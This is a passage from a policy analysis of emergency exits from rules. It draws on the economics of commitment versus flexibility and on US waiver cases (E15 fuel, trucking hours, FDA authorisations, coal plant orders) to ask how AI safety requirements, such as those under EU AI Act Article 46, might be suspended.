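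Switzerland manages without an outside judge of this kind, partly because emergency spending must be repaid, which leaves less to gain from falsely labelling spending as an emergency. But repayment depends on later parliaments, which can extend the deadline. It is also easier for a country with as little debt as Switzerland, whose net federal debt was 16.1 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025. A heavily indebted government would find it much harder to run the necessary surpluses, and might be more tempted to abolish the rule.

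The EU has not yet really tested an end date set in advance, because the national clause runs until 2028. *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Philipp Heimberger, 2026) describes the higher defence spending as structural, which suggests it will continue after the exemption ends. Governments would then have to fit it within their ordinary limits, and Heimberger expects social spending to be the most exposed to cuts. Governments will therefore have a strong reason to ask for an extension.

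## When is a rule with an emergency exit better than one without?

An emergency exit improves a rule when breaking the rule sometimes does much more good than harm, and when something keeps officials from using the exit for their own advantage. Officials can be restrained by consequences they suffer for using the exit or by a check from somebody else. If neither exists, a rule with no exit may be better, even though it will do harm in some real crises. Economists developed this theory mainly for public spending and central banks, so applying it to AI safety requirements is an inference.

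### Commitment and flexibility

Officials who apply a rule in a crisis will know more about the situation than the people who wrote it, but they may also want to break it too often. A stricter rule prevents abuse but leaves officials less room to act on what they know. Economists call this the tradeoff between commitment and flexibility.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models the trade-off with a person saving for the future. The person's need for money today varies, and nobody else can observe it. When the time comes, the person is tempted to spend more than the need justifies. The person can rule out some choices beforehand but cannot insure against high needs. If the probabilities of different levels of need meet a certain condition, the best restriction is a minimum amount of savings with complete freedom above it. The same reasoning supports a simple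 spending cap for a government that values spending more than its citizens do.

This rule has no emergency exit. Everyone whose need exceeds a certain level faces the same limit. If the rule offered the neediest people a choice of higher amounts, they would pick more than even the greatest need justifies, so the choice would not help. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best rule can include a penalty that destroys resources.

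The case against an emergency exit depends on two assumptions: that nobody can check a claim of need, and that nobody can make the claimant compensate others. An exit becomes more attractive when either assumption fails.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can suspend a safety rule in a crisis. Suspension causes expected harm of 8, and its benefit, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Ideally, the government would suspend the rule only when t exceeds 8, which happens a fifth of the time.

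The official who decides also gets a private benefit worth 3 from suspending the rule, perhaps in political credit. Suppose this benefit comes at somebody else's expense, so it adds nothing to society's total. The official then suspends the rule whenever t + 3 exceeds 8, so whenever t exceeds 5, which happens half the time.

| Arrangement | How often used | Average t when used | Net value per use | Average value |
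|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | Never | – | – | 0 |
| Unguarded exit | 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Official pays 3, which others receive | 1/5 | 9 | 9 − 8 = 1 | +0.2 |
| Official loses 3, which nobody receives | 1/5 | 9 | 9 − 8 − 3 = −2 | −0.4 |
| Assessor approves only sound requests, at 0.5 each | 1/5 | 9 | 9 − 8 − 0.5 = 0.5 | +0.1 |

The last column is the value per use multiplied by how often the official uses the exit. With the unguarded exit, suspensions with t above 8 add 0.2 on average, but those with t between 5 and 8 lose 0.45, so the government would do better with no exit.

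A charge of 3 cancels the private gain, and the official then decides as society would want. If the charge is a fine paid into public funds, others gain what the official loses. If it is a month of pointless paperwork, the official makes the same decisions, but society loses 3 each time the official uses the exit, which is worse than having no charge at all.

The assessor's result assumes that officials make only sound requests, for instance because they face a penalty for unsound ones. If they could make unsound requests without penalty and hope the assessor approved them by mistake, they would ask whenever t exceeded 5. The assessor would then handle requests half the time, which would subtract an average of 0.25, and the average value would fall to −0.05 even if the assessor never made a mistake.

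The harm from suspending the rule matters a great deal. With the private gain still at 3, the average values are:

| Harm | Unguarded exit | Official pays 3 to others | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.80 | +1.25 | +1.00 |
| 7 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.30 |
| 8 | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 9 | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0 |

If the harm c is between the private gain b and 10, the unguarded exit is worth ((10 − c)² − b²)/20. It is therefore better than no exit only if the private gain is smaller than 10 − c, the net benefit in the best possible case. With a harm of 8, the exit is worth +0.15 if the private gain is 1, 0 if it is 2, and −0.6 if it is 4.

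The charge can differ from the private gain. When the private gain is 3 and the harm is 8, any charge between 1 and 5 makes the exit better than no exit, provided that others receive the money.

But a charge only corrects the official's motives. Suppose the harm of 8 is an average, with harm of 3 in nine cases out of ten and 53 in the tenth. An official who ignores the rare disaster will always suspend the rule, which has an average value of −3. A charge of 3 would still leave an average loss of 1.05. An assessor who counted the disaster would refuse every suspension with t below 8. This suggests that for AI requirements that guard against rare but irreversible harm, a check matters more than a charge, as long as the assessor doesn't share the official's mistake.

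### Making the exit costly to use

Lohmann (1992) analysed an emergency exit for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than society does. This makes a promise of low inflation believable, but the banker then reacts too little when a shock hits the economy. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing the banker, even though doing so would also harm the government. Dismissal is worth that harm only in an extreme shock, so when one hits, the banker gives way first and the government may never have to carry out the threat.

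The result assumes that the government can choose both the central banker's preferences and the cost of overriding the banker. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, call this assumption implausible. They also note that people must believe the government would intervene in a severe crisis but not in normal times.

Some governments have this kind of exit. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert doubt that anyone can define such circumstances precisely, and a vague definition would let a government intervene in milder ones. The definition of an emergency in American budget law has the same weakness.

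Their alternative, which has no override, is a committee of two central bankers who serve overlapping terms. The public doesn't know whether a new member is strict about inflation. A lenient newcomer therefore has a reason to act strictly to build a reputation, but will stop doing so when a shock is large enough. As a result, the committee tends to be strict in normal times and flexible in extreme ones. A fixed rule can still do better if shocks vary little and few of the possible members are strict.

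*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) models a government that fixes its exchange rate but can change it in a crisis. Obstfeld finds that a fixed cost to society as a whole for using this exit cannot by itself lead the government to make the best choices. The cost has to fall on the policymaker without also falling on everyone else, such as a salary cut that goes back into the government budget. In the worked example, the same difference separates +0.2 from −0.4.

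Obstfeld warns mainly about expectations of devaluation. Workers agree their wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they expect it to, they ask for higher wages, which reduces employment and makes devaluation more tempting. The exit can therefore lead to a much worse outcome than a permanently fixed rate, even if the policymaker faces the right penalty for devaluing. Unemployment can stay high through long periods without a devaluation. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12 per cent in 1989, compared with a European Community average of 9.6 per cent.

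An AI exemption could have a similar effect if developers expected waivers and prepared less for tests. In the worked example, the exit with a charge is worth only 0.2, so it would be worse than no exit if the lost preparation were worth more than that.

The only available penalties for breaking a rule often hurt society as well as the rule-breaker. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies this problem for deficit limits. The number of countries with fiscal rules rose from 7 in 1990 to 92 in 2015, but governments comply with the limits only about half the time. In the paper's model, the government overvalues current spending, and only the government knows how urgently the spending is needed. Society can commit to penalties in advance, but they are limited in size and hurt both society and the government.

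Under these assumptions, society should impose either no penalty or the largest one available. In the worked example, a moderate wasted penalty of 2 lowers the average value from −0.25 to −0.45, because the official still suspends the rule 30 per cent of the time and society bears the penalty each time. A penalty of 5 stops all suspensions and raises the average value to 0.

If the likelihood of different shocks meets a further condition, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest penalty for any breach. The government should sometimes break the limit and accept the penalty, but only if the available penalties are weak and severe shocks are fairly rare, so a breach doesn't prove that the rule has failed. If society expects large needs often, it should loosen the limit, because punishing frequent breaches would do too much harm. Halac and Yared cite the Swiss debt brake, which requires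 later repayment, as a real rule of this general kind.

The penalty can also be informal. Bond investors charge EU countries that break the fiscal rules 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more interest on average than those that comply. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration kept ignoring it. A breach can therefore also weaken compliance by later governments, and the official who uses the exit may not care about that.

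### Checking each request

A check removes the assumption that only the official can know how great the need is. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit to the spending problem. The audit costs money but reveals the true need perfectly. If it is cheap enough, the best rule has three zones:

- Up to a limit, the official can spend freely.
- For needs somewhat above the limit, the official still has to stay within it.
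- For much larger needs, the official can request an audit and then spend the amount that the need justifies.

An official who requests an audit without a large enough need faces punishment. This stops officials with small needs from claiming large ones, so the threat of punishment also affects officials who never request an audit.

The middle zone exists because auditing a small excess costs more than it gains. In the worked example, where an audit costs 0.5, crises with t between 8 and 8.5 justify a suspension but not the added cost of an audit. Allowing requests only above 8.5 raises the average value slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.11. Auditing everyone is never the best policy, however little an audit costs, because offering officials with small needs a modest amount without an audit costs less.

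When audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middle-sized requests and let the largest through unchecked. This saves on audits, but the rule-maker must overspend on some requests so that officials with middling needs don't pretend to have the largest ones, and must stick to decisions that look wasteful once the facts are known. If the rule-maker can't promise to do that, the three-zone rule is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Legislatures find such promises difficult, so the three-zone rule is the more realistic model for them.

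The spending model applies only partly to AI. A required test usually has no range of amounts from which a developer could choose freely. The large-need zone is easier to adapt, as a waiver that requires an outside assessment and is available only in severe crises. But the spending model assumes a quick, accurate audit, and it may be impossible to judge within hours whether an untested AI system would help repair a power grid.

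*The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) studies how checks should change over time. In its main example, a chief executive proposes companies to buy and the board decides whether to investigate first. The executive wants a deal even if it is bad. When checks are cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should promise to accept any proposal at a deadline and check less as that date approaches. It can check less because it would refuse every later deal from an executive caught lying, and the executive has more to lose from that as the deadline nears.

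When time is short and a bad deal is worse than none, the board may need to check more as time runs out, because the executive has less chance of a future deal and so less to lose by being caught. Emergency waivers are probably closer to this case, since it makes little sense to promise a waiver by a certain date regardless of need. An official about to leave office would then need closer supervision than one who expects to ask again. The analogy is loose, though, because the board can approve only one deal, while a government may approve many waivers.

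### Do emergency powers ratchet upward?

The worked example assumes that a suspension ends with the crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments typically keep part of the power they gain in an emergency. His 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* attributes most of the growth of the US federal government in the twentieth century to the two world wars and the Great Depression, according to Econlib. After each crisis the government gave up much of its new power but never returned to its earlier level, a pattern Higgs calls the ratchet effect. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, he writes that opportunists inside and outside government play a part in every phase of this process, much like the official with a private gain.

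Even a small chance of a ratchet could make an otherwise good exit worthless. Suppose the official faces the charge of 3 and decides correctly, but each suspension may last a second period, bringing no benefit and doing another 8 of harm. The average gain per use is 1, so a one-in-eight chance of a second period cancels it. The official could allow for this risk by suspending the rule only when t exceeds 9, but the exit would then be worth 0.05.

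Some emergencies have lasted for decades. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* lists Algeria's, from 1992 to 2011, and Egypt's, from 1981 to 2012. President Harry Truman declared one in 1950 because of the Korean War. The government later used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam, and it remained in force until 1976. Ackerman (2004) feared a cycle in which each terrorist attack leads to more repressive laws. He warned that even four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over half a century would devastate civil liberties.

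These examples show that emergency powers can persist, but not how often they do. Governments may roll back many other powers without attracting much attention. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this more optimistic view in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They criticise the "strict" position that constitutional rules should not relax in an emergency, and the ratchet is one of the arguments they reject.

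Posner and Vermeule question the ratchet on conceptual, institutional, psychological and normative grounds. Their institutional objection is the most useful here because it concerns the mechanism that would keep a power in place. A legislature can normally repeal a power it has granted, so a ratchet requires some reason for the legislature not to. Congress kept the exemption for war spending because ending it would have required cuts. An AI waiver could persist because people had come to rely on the untested model.

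A lasting change may be justified, because a crisis may reveal a danger that the old rules underestimated. In a reply to fellow law professor Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that public support for security measures may reflect "a simple recalculation of costs". Keeping a power for that reason would be learning from the crisis, although it would look the same as a ratchet from outside.

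The two sides can also argue about different claims. An abstract of Tushnet (2004), *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, describes the claim under attack as the view that emergency responses "inevitably" reduce constitutional protections. A few clear reversals would disprove that claim, but not the weaker one that governments keep emergency powers too often.

The choice of baseline also matters. In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs compares government after a crisis with the level it would have reached without one. Suppose a government's size is 100 and growing by 2 a year when a crisis pushes it to 150. Five years after the crisis began, it has fallen to 108. That is larger than before the crisis, which would suggest a ratchet, but smaller than the 110 it would have reached anyway,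 so Higgs's comparison would not suggest one. Vermeule (2008) proposes judging instead by whether executives receive more new authority than rational legislators would give them.

A good test would start with every power that a group of governments adopted in a crisis, including those they soon repealed. Researchers would record which powers were still in force after one, five and ten years, how often officials used them and whether the original danger remained. They would compare the results with similar places that had no crisis, or with earlier trends. The results would support Higgs if powers often outlived the danger because nobody acted to end them, and Posner and Vermeule if most powers lapsed or if legislators kept them mainly after reviewing a continuing threat.

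Existing measures cover only part of this. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* introduces yearly counts of regulatory restrictions in each American state from 2018 to 2020. The counts end during the pandemic, so they alone can't show which restrictions states later kept. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) discusses evidence that crises permanently enlarge the public sector, but a government can grow without keeping its emergency powers.

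Higgs also argues, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological, such as the contacts and beliefs that officials gain from wartime service. He thinks no statistical series can capture them. If he is right, a study finding that few powers survived would not fully answer him, but his theory is also harder to disprove.

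The American budget exemption gives each side some support. Use of the emergency label fell sharply the year after Congress paid for recovery from Hurricane Sandy, so a surge can end quickly. But the label remained available, and Congress later applied it to routine costs. Counting only the AI waivers in force would therefore be a mistake, because the range of uses that officials consider normal may keep growing even while that number falls.

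## What happens when other safety rules are waived in emergencies?

Some waivers of safety rules end within days, while others return every summer or every three months until businesses plan around them. The difference seems to depend more on whether the emergency has a visible end and whether anyone besides the official granting the waiver has a say. Short time limits don't explain it, because officials can usually renew a waiver as often as they like.

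The evidence comes from four American cases: summer petrol, truck drivers' hours, emergency medical products and electricity supply. Most of the rules in these cases protect people's health or lives, so they are a closer match for AI safety requirements than budget limits, which protect money.

### How a national emergency begins and ends

An American president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. The declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other laws. The Brennan Center for Justice counts at least 150 of these powers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court put the brakes on Trump*. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that nearly 100 provisions require only the declaration.

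Congress tried to limit these declarations with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, which the president can do without anyone's approval. By February 2026, presidents had made 91 declarations under the act, and more than half were still in effect. The oldest of those, on sanctions against Iran, dates from the Carter administration.

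Under the original National Emergencies Act, a simple majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such resolutions were unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress changed the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress now needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency if the president objects, so 34 senators are enough to keep it going. For example, both chambers voted to overturn President Trump's tariffs on Canada, but not by two thirds. Congress has effectively ended only one emergency, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO.

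The National Emergencies Act also requires a regular review, which has had little effect. Under the U.S. Code, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency every six months. In practice, the House and Senate treat this as an option for members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023).

Some members of Congress want national emergencies to lapse unless Congress approves them. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a 2019 bill under which an emergency would have expired after 30 days without that approval. Rep. Chip Roy's *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) would also require Congress to approve each yearly renewal, so a majority in either chamber could then end an emergency by refusing to renew it. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such bill.

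Courts often decline to decide whether a national emergency exists, but they are more willing to decide whether a law grants the power the president has used. The Supreme Court blocked both President Biden's cancellation of student debt and President Trump's global tariffs because the laws they relied on did not grant those powers. Judges therefore have more to enforce when an emergency law sets its own specific conditions than when there is only a declaration. The fuel, trucking and medical waivers below rest on laws with such conditions, and the energy case combines such a law with a declaration of national emergency.

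### Petrol with 15 per cent ethanol

E15 is petrol with 15 per cent ethanol instead of the usual 10. Federal rules generally ban its sale from 1 June to 15 September, because petrol evaporates more easily in hot weather and the vapour helps form smog. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that only Congress could allow sales nationwide all year. Texas Farm Bureau's *EPA announces emergency waiver for summer E15 fuel sales* recounts that Congress has not done so and that administrations have used emergency waivers instead. The summer of 2026 was the fifth in a row with a waiver, according to Agri-Pulse's *Trump administration grants E15 waiver, calls for permanent fix*. Biden's administration granted waivers for the first three summers and Trump's for the next two.

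The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waive fuel rules in "extreme and unusual" supply circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented. A waiver can last at most 20 days. The power suits events such as a hurricane that shuts refineries, an example given in EPA's public log, *Fuel Waivers*. The log records no waivers in 2009, 2010, 2013 or 2015.

Covering a whole summer takes seven consecutive waivers. They start on 1 May so that suppliers can prepare, and run for 138 days, until 15 September. In 2026 EPA issued the first on 25 March and renewed it six times, most recently on 20 August. Five summers at that rate come to about 35 waivers.

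EPA has given different reasons for similar decisions. In July 2025, EPA (2025) wrote that petrol supply had "not materially improved" since the first waiver that year, and cited the national energy emergency. EPA's *August 29, 2025, E15 Reid Vapor Pressure Fuel Waiver* (2025) cited "global conflicts in multiple regions". The case was much stronger in 2026, because war in the Middle East had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The head of an ethanol trade group said that if conditions had ever justified an E15 waiver, "it would be now", according to Energy Connects' *Trump EPA Allows Summer Sales of Higher-Ethanol Gasoline*. He supports E15, so he was hardly criticising the earlier waivers, though some refiners had criticised them. EPA covered the whole summer in both years, so the length of the relief evidently no longer depends on how bad the shortage is.

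In its first letter of 2026, the EPA said it intended to keep issuing new waivers until the extreme circumstances had passed (EPA, 2026). This gives refiners and petrol stations useful certainty, but means the 20-day limit no longer forces a fresh decision.

There is little evidence of harm from the waivers. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Issues Emergency Fuel Waiver for Ongoing Nationwide E15 Gas Sales* (2026) notes that E15 worsens smog in hot weather, though many people in farming and the fuel industry consider that concern outdated. EPA's log includes no estimate of how much smog the waivers have added.

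EPA has made some of its other waivers narrower. From July 2026 it allowed the sale of higher-sulphur diesel in Alaska, but only above the Arctic Circle and only for certain older vehicles and equipment. By 10 November it had renewed that waiver six times too, so limiting a waiver's scope doesn't guarantee that it will end soon.

### Truck drivers' hours

Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. A driver carrying goods can generally drive for up to 11 hours after ten hours off duty. From 1992, an emergency declaration by the president, a state governor or the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) automatically lifted these limits for up to 30 days for drivers directly helping with relief.

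The declaration also lifted most of FMCSA's other safety rules, including those on driver qualifications, vehicle inspections and driving while ill. Drivers taking water to a flooded town may need to drive longer than usual, but they seldom need to skip brake inspections.

FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) narrowed the exemptions. When a governor or the agency itself declares a regional emergency, drivers are now automatically exempt only from the limits on driving hours, and only for 14 days. In local emergencies, the same exemption lasts five days. A presidential declaration still lifts the full set of rules for up to 30 days, partly because FMCSA doubted it had the authority to limit such a declaration.

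Two developments led to the change. The agency had to keep extending a Covid-19 exemption that began in 2020, which it narrowed to the hours limits in September 2021 and let expire in October 2022. Governors had also begun declaring emergencies for ordinary commercial reasons. One declaration covered all interstate shipments in December to get more toys into shops before Christmas, and another covered petrol deliveries to encourage travel after the pandemic. The 2023 rule therefore excludes labour strikes, driver shortages, inflation and other market conditions unless they immediately threaten human life and lead to a declared emergency.

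Truckers' and fuel suppliers' groups objected to these changes, saying there was no evidence that the exemptions had made roads more dangerous. FMCSA agreed that it had no specific quantitative evidence and relied on general research about fatigue. It also had no evidence that relief workers needed to be exempt from every safety rule, and decided that a rule should stay in force unless somebody shows that an exemption is necessary. That is a sensible default when nobody has collected the data, though it will sometimes keep a useless rule in place.

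The time limit has been harder to defend than the narrower scope. FMCSA first proposed five days for regional emergencies, but 22 of the 29 commenters opposed this, so the agency settled on 14. In January 2026, FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions; Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* proposed going back to 30. After the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024, for example, the agency had extended the exemption four times, and some decisions on extensions came so late that responders didn't know whether they could keep driving.

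FMCSA had expected little paperwork, estimating 50 extension requests a year at 15 minutes each, at a total cost to carriers and the government of about $2,600. The agency says exemptions lasted as long as relief work required both before and after 2023, so the shorter limit seems to have added uncertainty without ending many exemptions sooner. The proposal would keep the narrower scope, so drivers in a regional emergency would still have to follow the other safety rules.

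### Emergency authorisation of medical products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only with substantial evidence that it works and is safe. In an emergency it can authorise a product on less evidence. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA must then find that each product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

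The FDA's emergency use authorisation differs from the fuel and trucking waivers because it replaces the usual standard with a lower one. The FDA can also attach conditions, such as limiting who may receive the product and requiring reports of side effects, and it can revise or revoke an authorisation as evidence arrives.

When Congress created the power in 2004, the secretary's declaration lapsed after a year unless renewed. Congress removed that limit in 2013, so a declaration now continues until the secretary ends it. The main public health emergency for Covid-19 ended in May 2023, but authorisations continued under separate declarations.

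Individual products can still lose their authorisation quickly. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later, on 15 June, because the drugs were unlikely to work and could cause serious heart problems. By then a large British trial, RECOVERY, had found no benefit. In its published results, 27 per cent of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent given usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the results made a worthwhile benefit very unlikely. The trial didn't measure how much harm the American authorisation did.

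Other products moved from emergency authorisation to full approval. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 and fully approved it for people aged 16 and over the following August. The manufacturer had a reason to finish the normal process because full approval would let it keep selling the vaccine after the emergency ended, whereas E15 sellers have no comparable process to complete.

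The FDA got worse results when it dropped even the lower standard. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, if they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation.

### The national energy emergency

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump declared a national energy emergency, saying the country's energy production and generation were insufficient. The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that American oil and gas production was at a record high at the time. A year later he extended the emergency without further explanation, according to Diamond.

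Federal agencies have used the declaration to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects. In April 2025, the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures aimed at completing a full environmental impact statement in about 28 days instead of up to two years. At the same time, the administration was trying to stop wind projects, and Diamond finds this hard to reconcile with an energy shortage. The objection is strong, although a government could argue that it needs power plants that run in any weather.

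The orders to power plants rest on a separate law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary require a plant to run during an emergency that results from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes". Since 2015, these orders have also overridden conflicting environmental rules. An order that conflicts with such rules lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains.

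Many of these orders are brief. In the last eight days of January 2026, during severe winter weather, the Energy Department issued 15 orders, mostly at the request of grid operators and power companies that needed extra generation. It extended several, but the last expired on 14 February, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

The department has also ordered old plants to stay open, which POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* describes as a new use of the law. It issued the first of these orders in May 2025 without a request from the grid operators. By April 2026 the department had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity.

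The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was the first. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025 and had bought a gas plant to help replace it. The state's regulator and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan. Shortly before the closing date, the department ordered the plant to stay open for 90 days. It has since issued six more orders, the latest of which runs until 12 February 2027.

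The measured harm is mostly financial. Utility Dive reported that Consumers Energy spent $401 million keeping the plant open through March 2026 and earned back $221 million by selling power, leaving $180 million for electricity customers to pay. By November the company put its spending at more than $300 million, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). That figure is probably net of sales, since it is lower than the $401 million spent through March.

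Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented a blackout. In *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), its sixth for Campbell, the Department of Energy answers that the plant produced about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, an average of roughly 28 per cent of its capacity. This shows that the plant was running, but not that customers would have lost power without it. The order's better evidence is that MISO had to declare energy emergency alerts during a winter storm in January. But the order also notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, had rated the region's risk for 2026 as normal in its latest winter assessment.

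The justification explicitly includes demand from AI data centres. The order quotes Trump's description of "an unprecedented surge in electricity demand" driven partly by their expansion, and cites forecasts that data centres will keep adding to demand in 2027 and beyond. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), issued during the January storm, also calls them a "new and increasing source of load growth". That order let the grid operator PJM call on backup generators at data centres to relieve strain on the grid.

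The sixth Campbell order relies on plant closures, extreme weather and slow construction of new generation as well as data centres. It cites a forecast that demand in the region will grow by 3.1 to 5.1 per cent a year, or about 16 to 28 per cent over five years. The forecast combines data centres with new factories and other businesses, so it doesn't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Growth of that size could well cause shortages, but it would fail the budget test of being sudden and unforeseen because grid planners can see it coming years ahead.

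On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the first Campbell order. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) holds that the power covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department rather than by the states. States are responsible for long-term planning, and Michigan had planned for the closure. The judges wrote that the department's interpretation "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

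The ruling has not closed the plant. The order that the court set aside had expired more than a year earlier, and the department issued its seventh order on 13 November while asking the full court to rehear the case. In *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, Daly (2026) says the new order defies the court. A coalition of states led by West Virginia supports the department and told the court that the ruling wrongly limits federal power "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

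In its sixth order, the department also argues that a retired coal plant would be difficult to restart, because its workers, contracts and permits may be gone, so the plant must run for as long as the shortage is likely to last. This concern is reasonable, but it applies equally at every renewal, and a shortage caused by rising demand may last for years.

### Which waivers ended and which became routine

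| Waiver | Limit on each waiver | Repetition | Measured harm | Later reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer E15 | 20 days | Seven waivers in 2026, the fifth summer | No estimate in EPA's log | None; bill stalled |
| Truckers' hours, regional emergencies | 30 days, then 14 from 2023 | Covid relief extended until October 2022 | No usable crash data | Hours limits only, from 2023 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | No fixed limit | None; revoked after 79 days | Trial found no benefit; heart risks | None needed |
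| Power orders in the January 2026 storm | 90 days, but mostly under two weeks | Several extended once | Not measured | None |
| Campbell coal plant | 90 days | Seven orders since May 2025 | $180 million net cost by March 2026 | First order set aside; appeal pending |

Four cases chosen for being informative cannot show how often emergency waivers become routine.

The two kinds of power order are the fairest comparison because they share the same law, department and 90-day maximum. The department issued the January orders mostly at the request of companies dealing with a storm, and those companies had little reason to ask again once the weather improved. Nobody running the grid had asked for the first Campbell order, and growth in demand has no obvious end. The E15 waivers also respond to a lasting problem, a law that Congress has not changed.

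Repeated renewal can still be justified. The Energy Department has renewed 90-day orders for Puerto Rico's fragile grid since 2025, and Utility Dive counts them among the responses to real emergencies. Relief may need to continue throughout a long emergency, but a legislature then has time to write a proper rule.

The waivers that ended also tended to have someone who could end them in response to evidence. The FDA could revoke the hydroxychloroquine authorisation when trial results arrived, without waiting for the pandemic to end. The EPA and the Energy Department can also stop renewing their waivers, but each decides for itself whether its emergency continues, and renewing avoids a conflict with the businesses or politicians who want the waiver.

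Evidence of how a waiver affects safety exists only if someone collects it from the start. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration began collecting data on its Covid-19 exemption in September 2021, more than a year after the exemption took effect, and the data were too limited to show whether it had affected safety.

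## Which AI safety requirements can already be suspended?

Officials in the European Union and the United States can already set aside several AI safety requirements, mostly without declaring an emergency. The European rules are fairly strict, since police may use an AI system in an urgent case before asking permission but must stop if permission is refused. The Pentagon has the widest power. One of its boards can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including tests, with no stated time limit. The governors of California and New York could probably also suspend their states' AI safety laws under general emergency laws.

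### The EU: use a system first, finish the assessment later

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to run a power grid or sort job applicants. Before selling such a system or putting it to work, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets standards such as those for accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Article 46* lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator for products on sale, authorise a specific system before the provider has finished the assessment. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets.

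The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment is under way, and the provider has to finish the assessment "without undue delay". Tying the waiver to the normal process is probably better than setting a short limit that officials can renew, because the provider must complete that process to stay on the market, as with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The weakness is that the article doesn't define "undue delay".

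Police and civil protection authorities can go further. If public security urgently requires it, or somebody's life or safety is in imminent danger, they may start using a high-risk system without authorisation and request it during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. Police could discard a list of suspects, but a civil protection agency that had used the system to work out how to restart a power grid could hardly undo the restart.

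Article 46 lets a provider postpone the assessment but not the act's standards, because the regulator may authorise a system only after concluding that it meets them. It is hard to see how a regulator could reach that conclusion within hours without the assessment, so it would probably have to rely on the provider's word. This may matter less because providers carry out many of these assessments themselves. Among the uses that the act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems such as facial recognition currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July.

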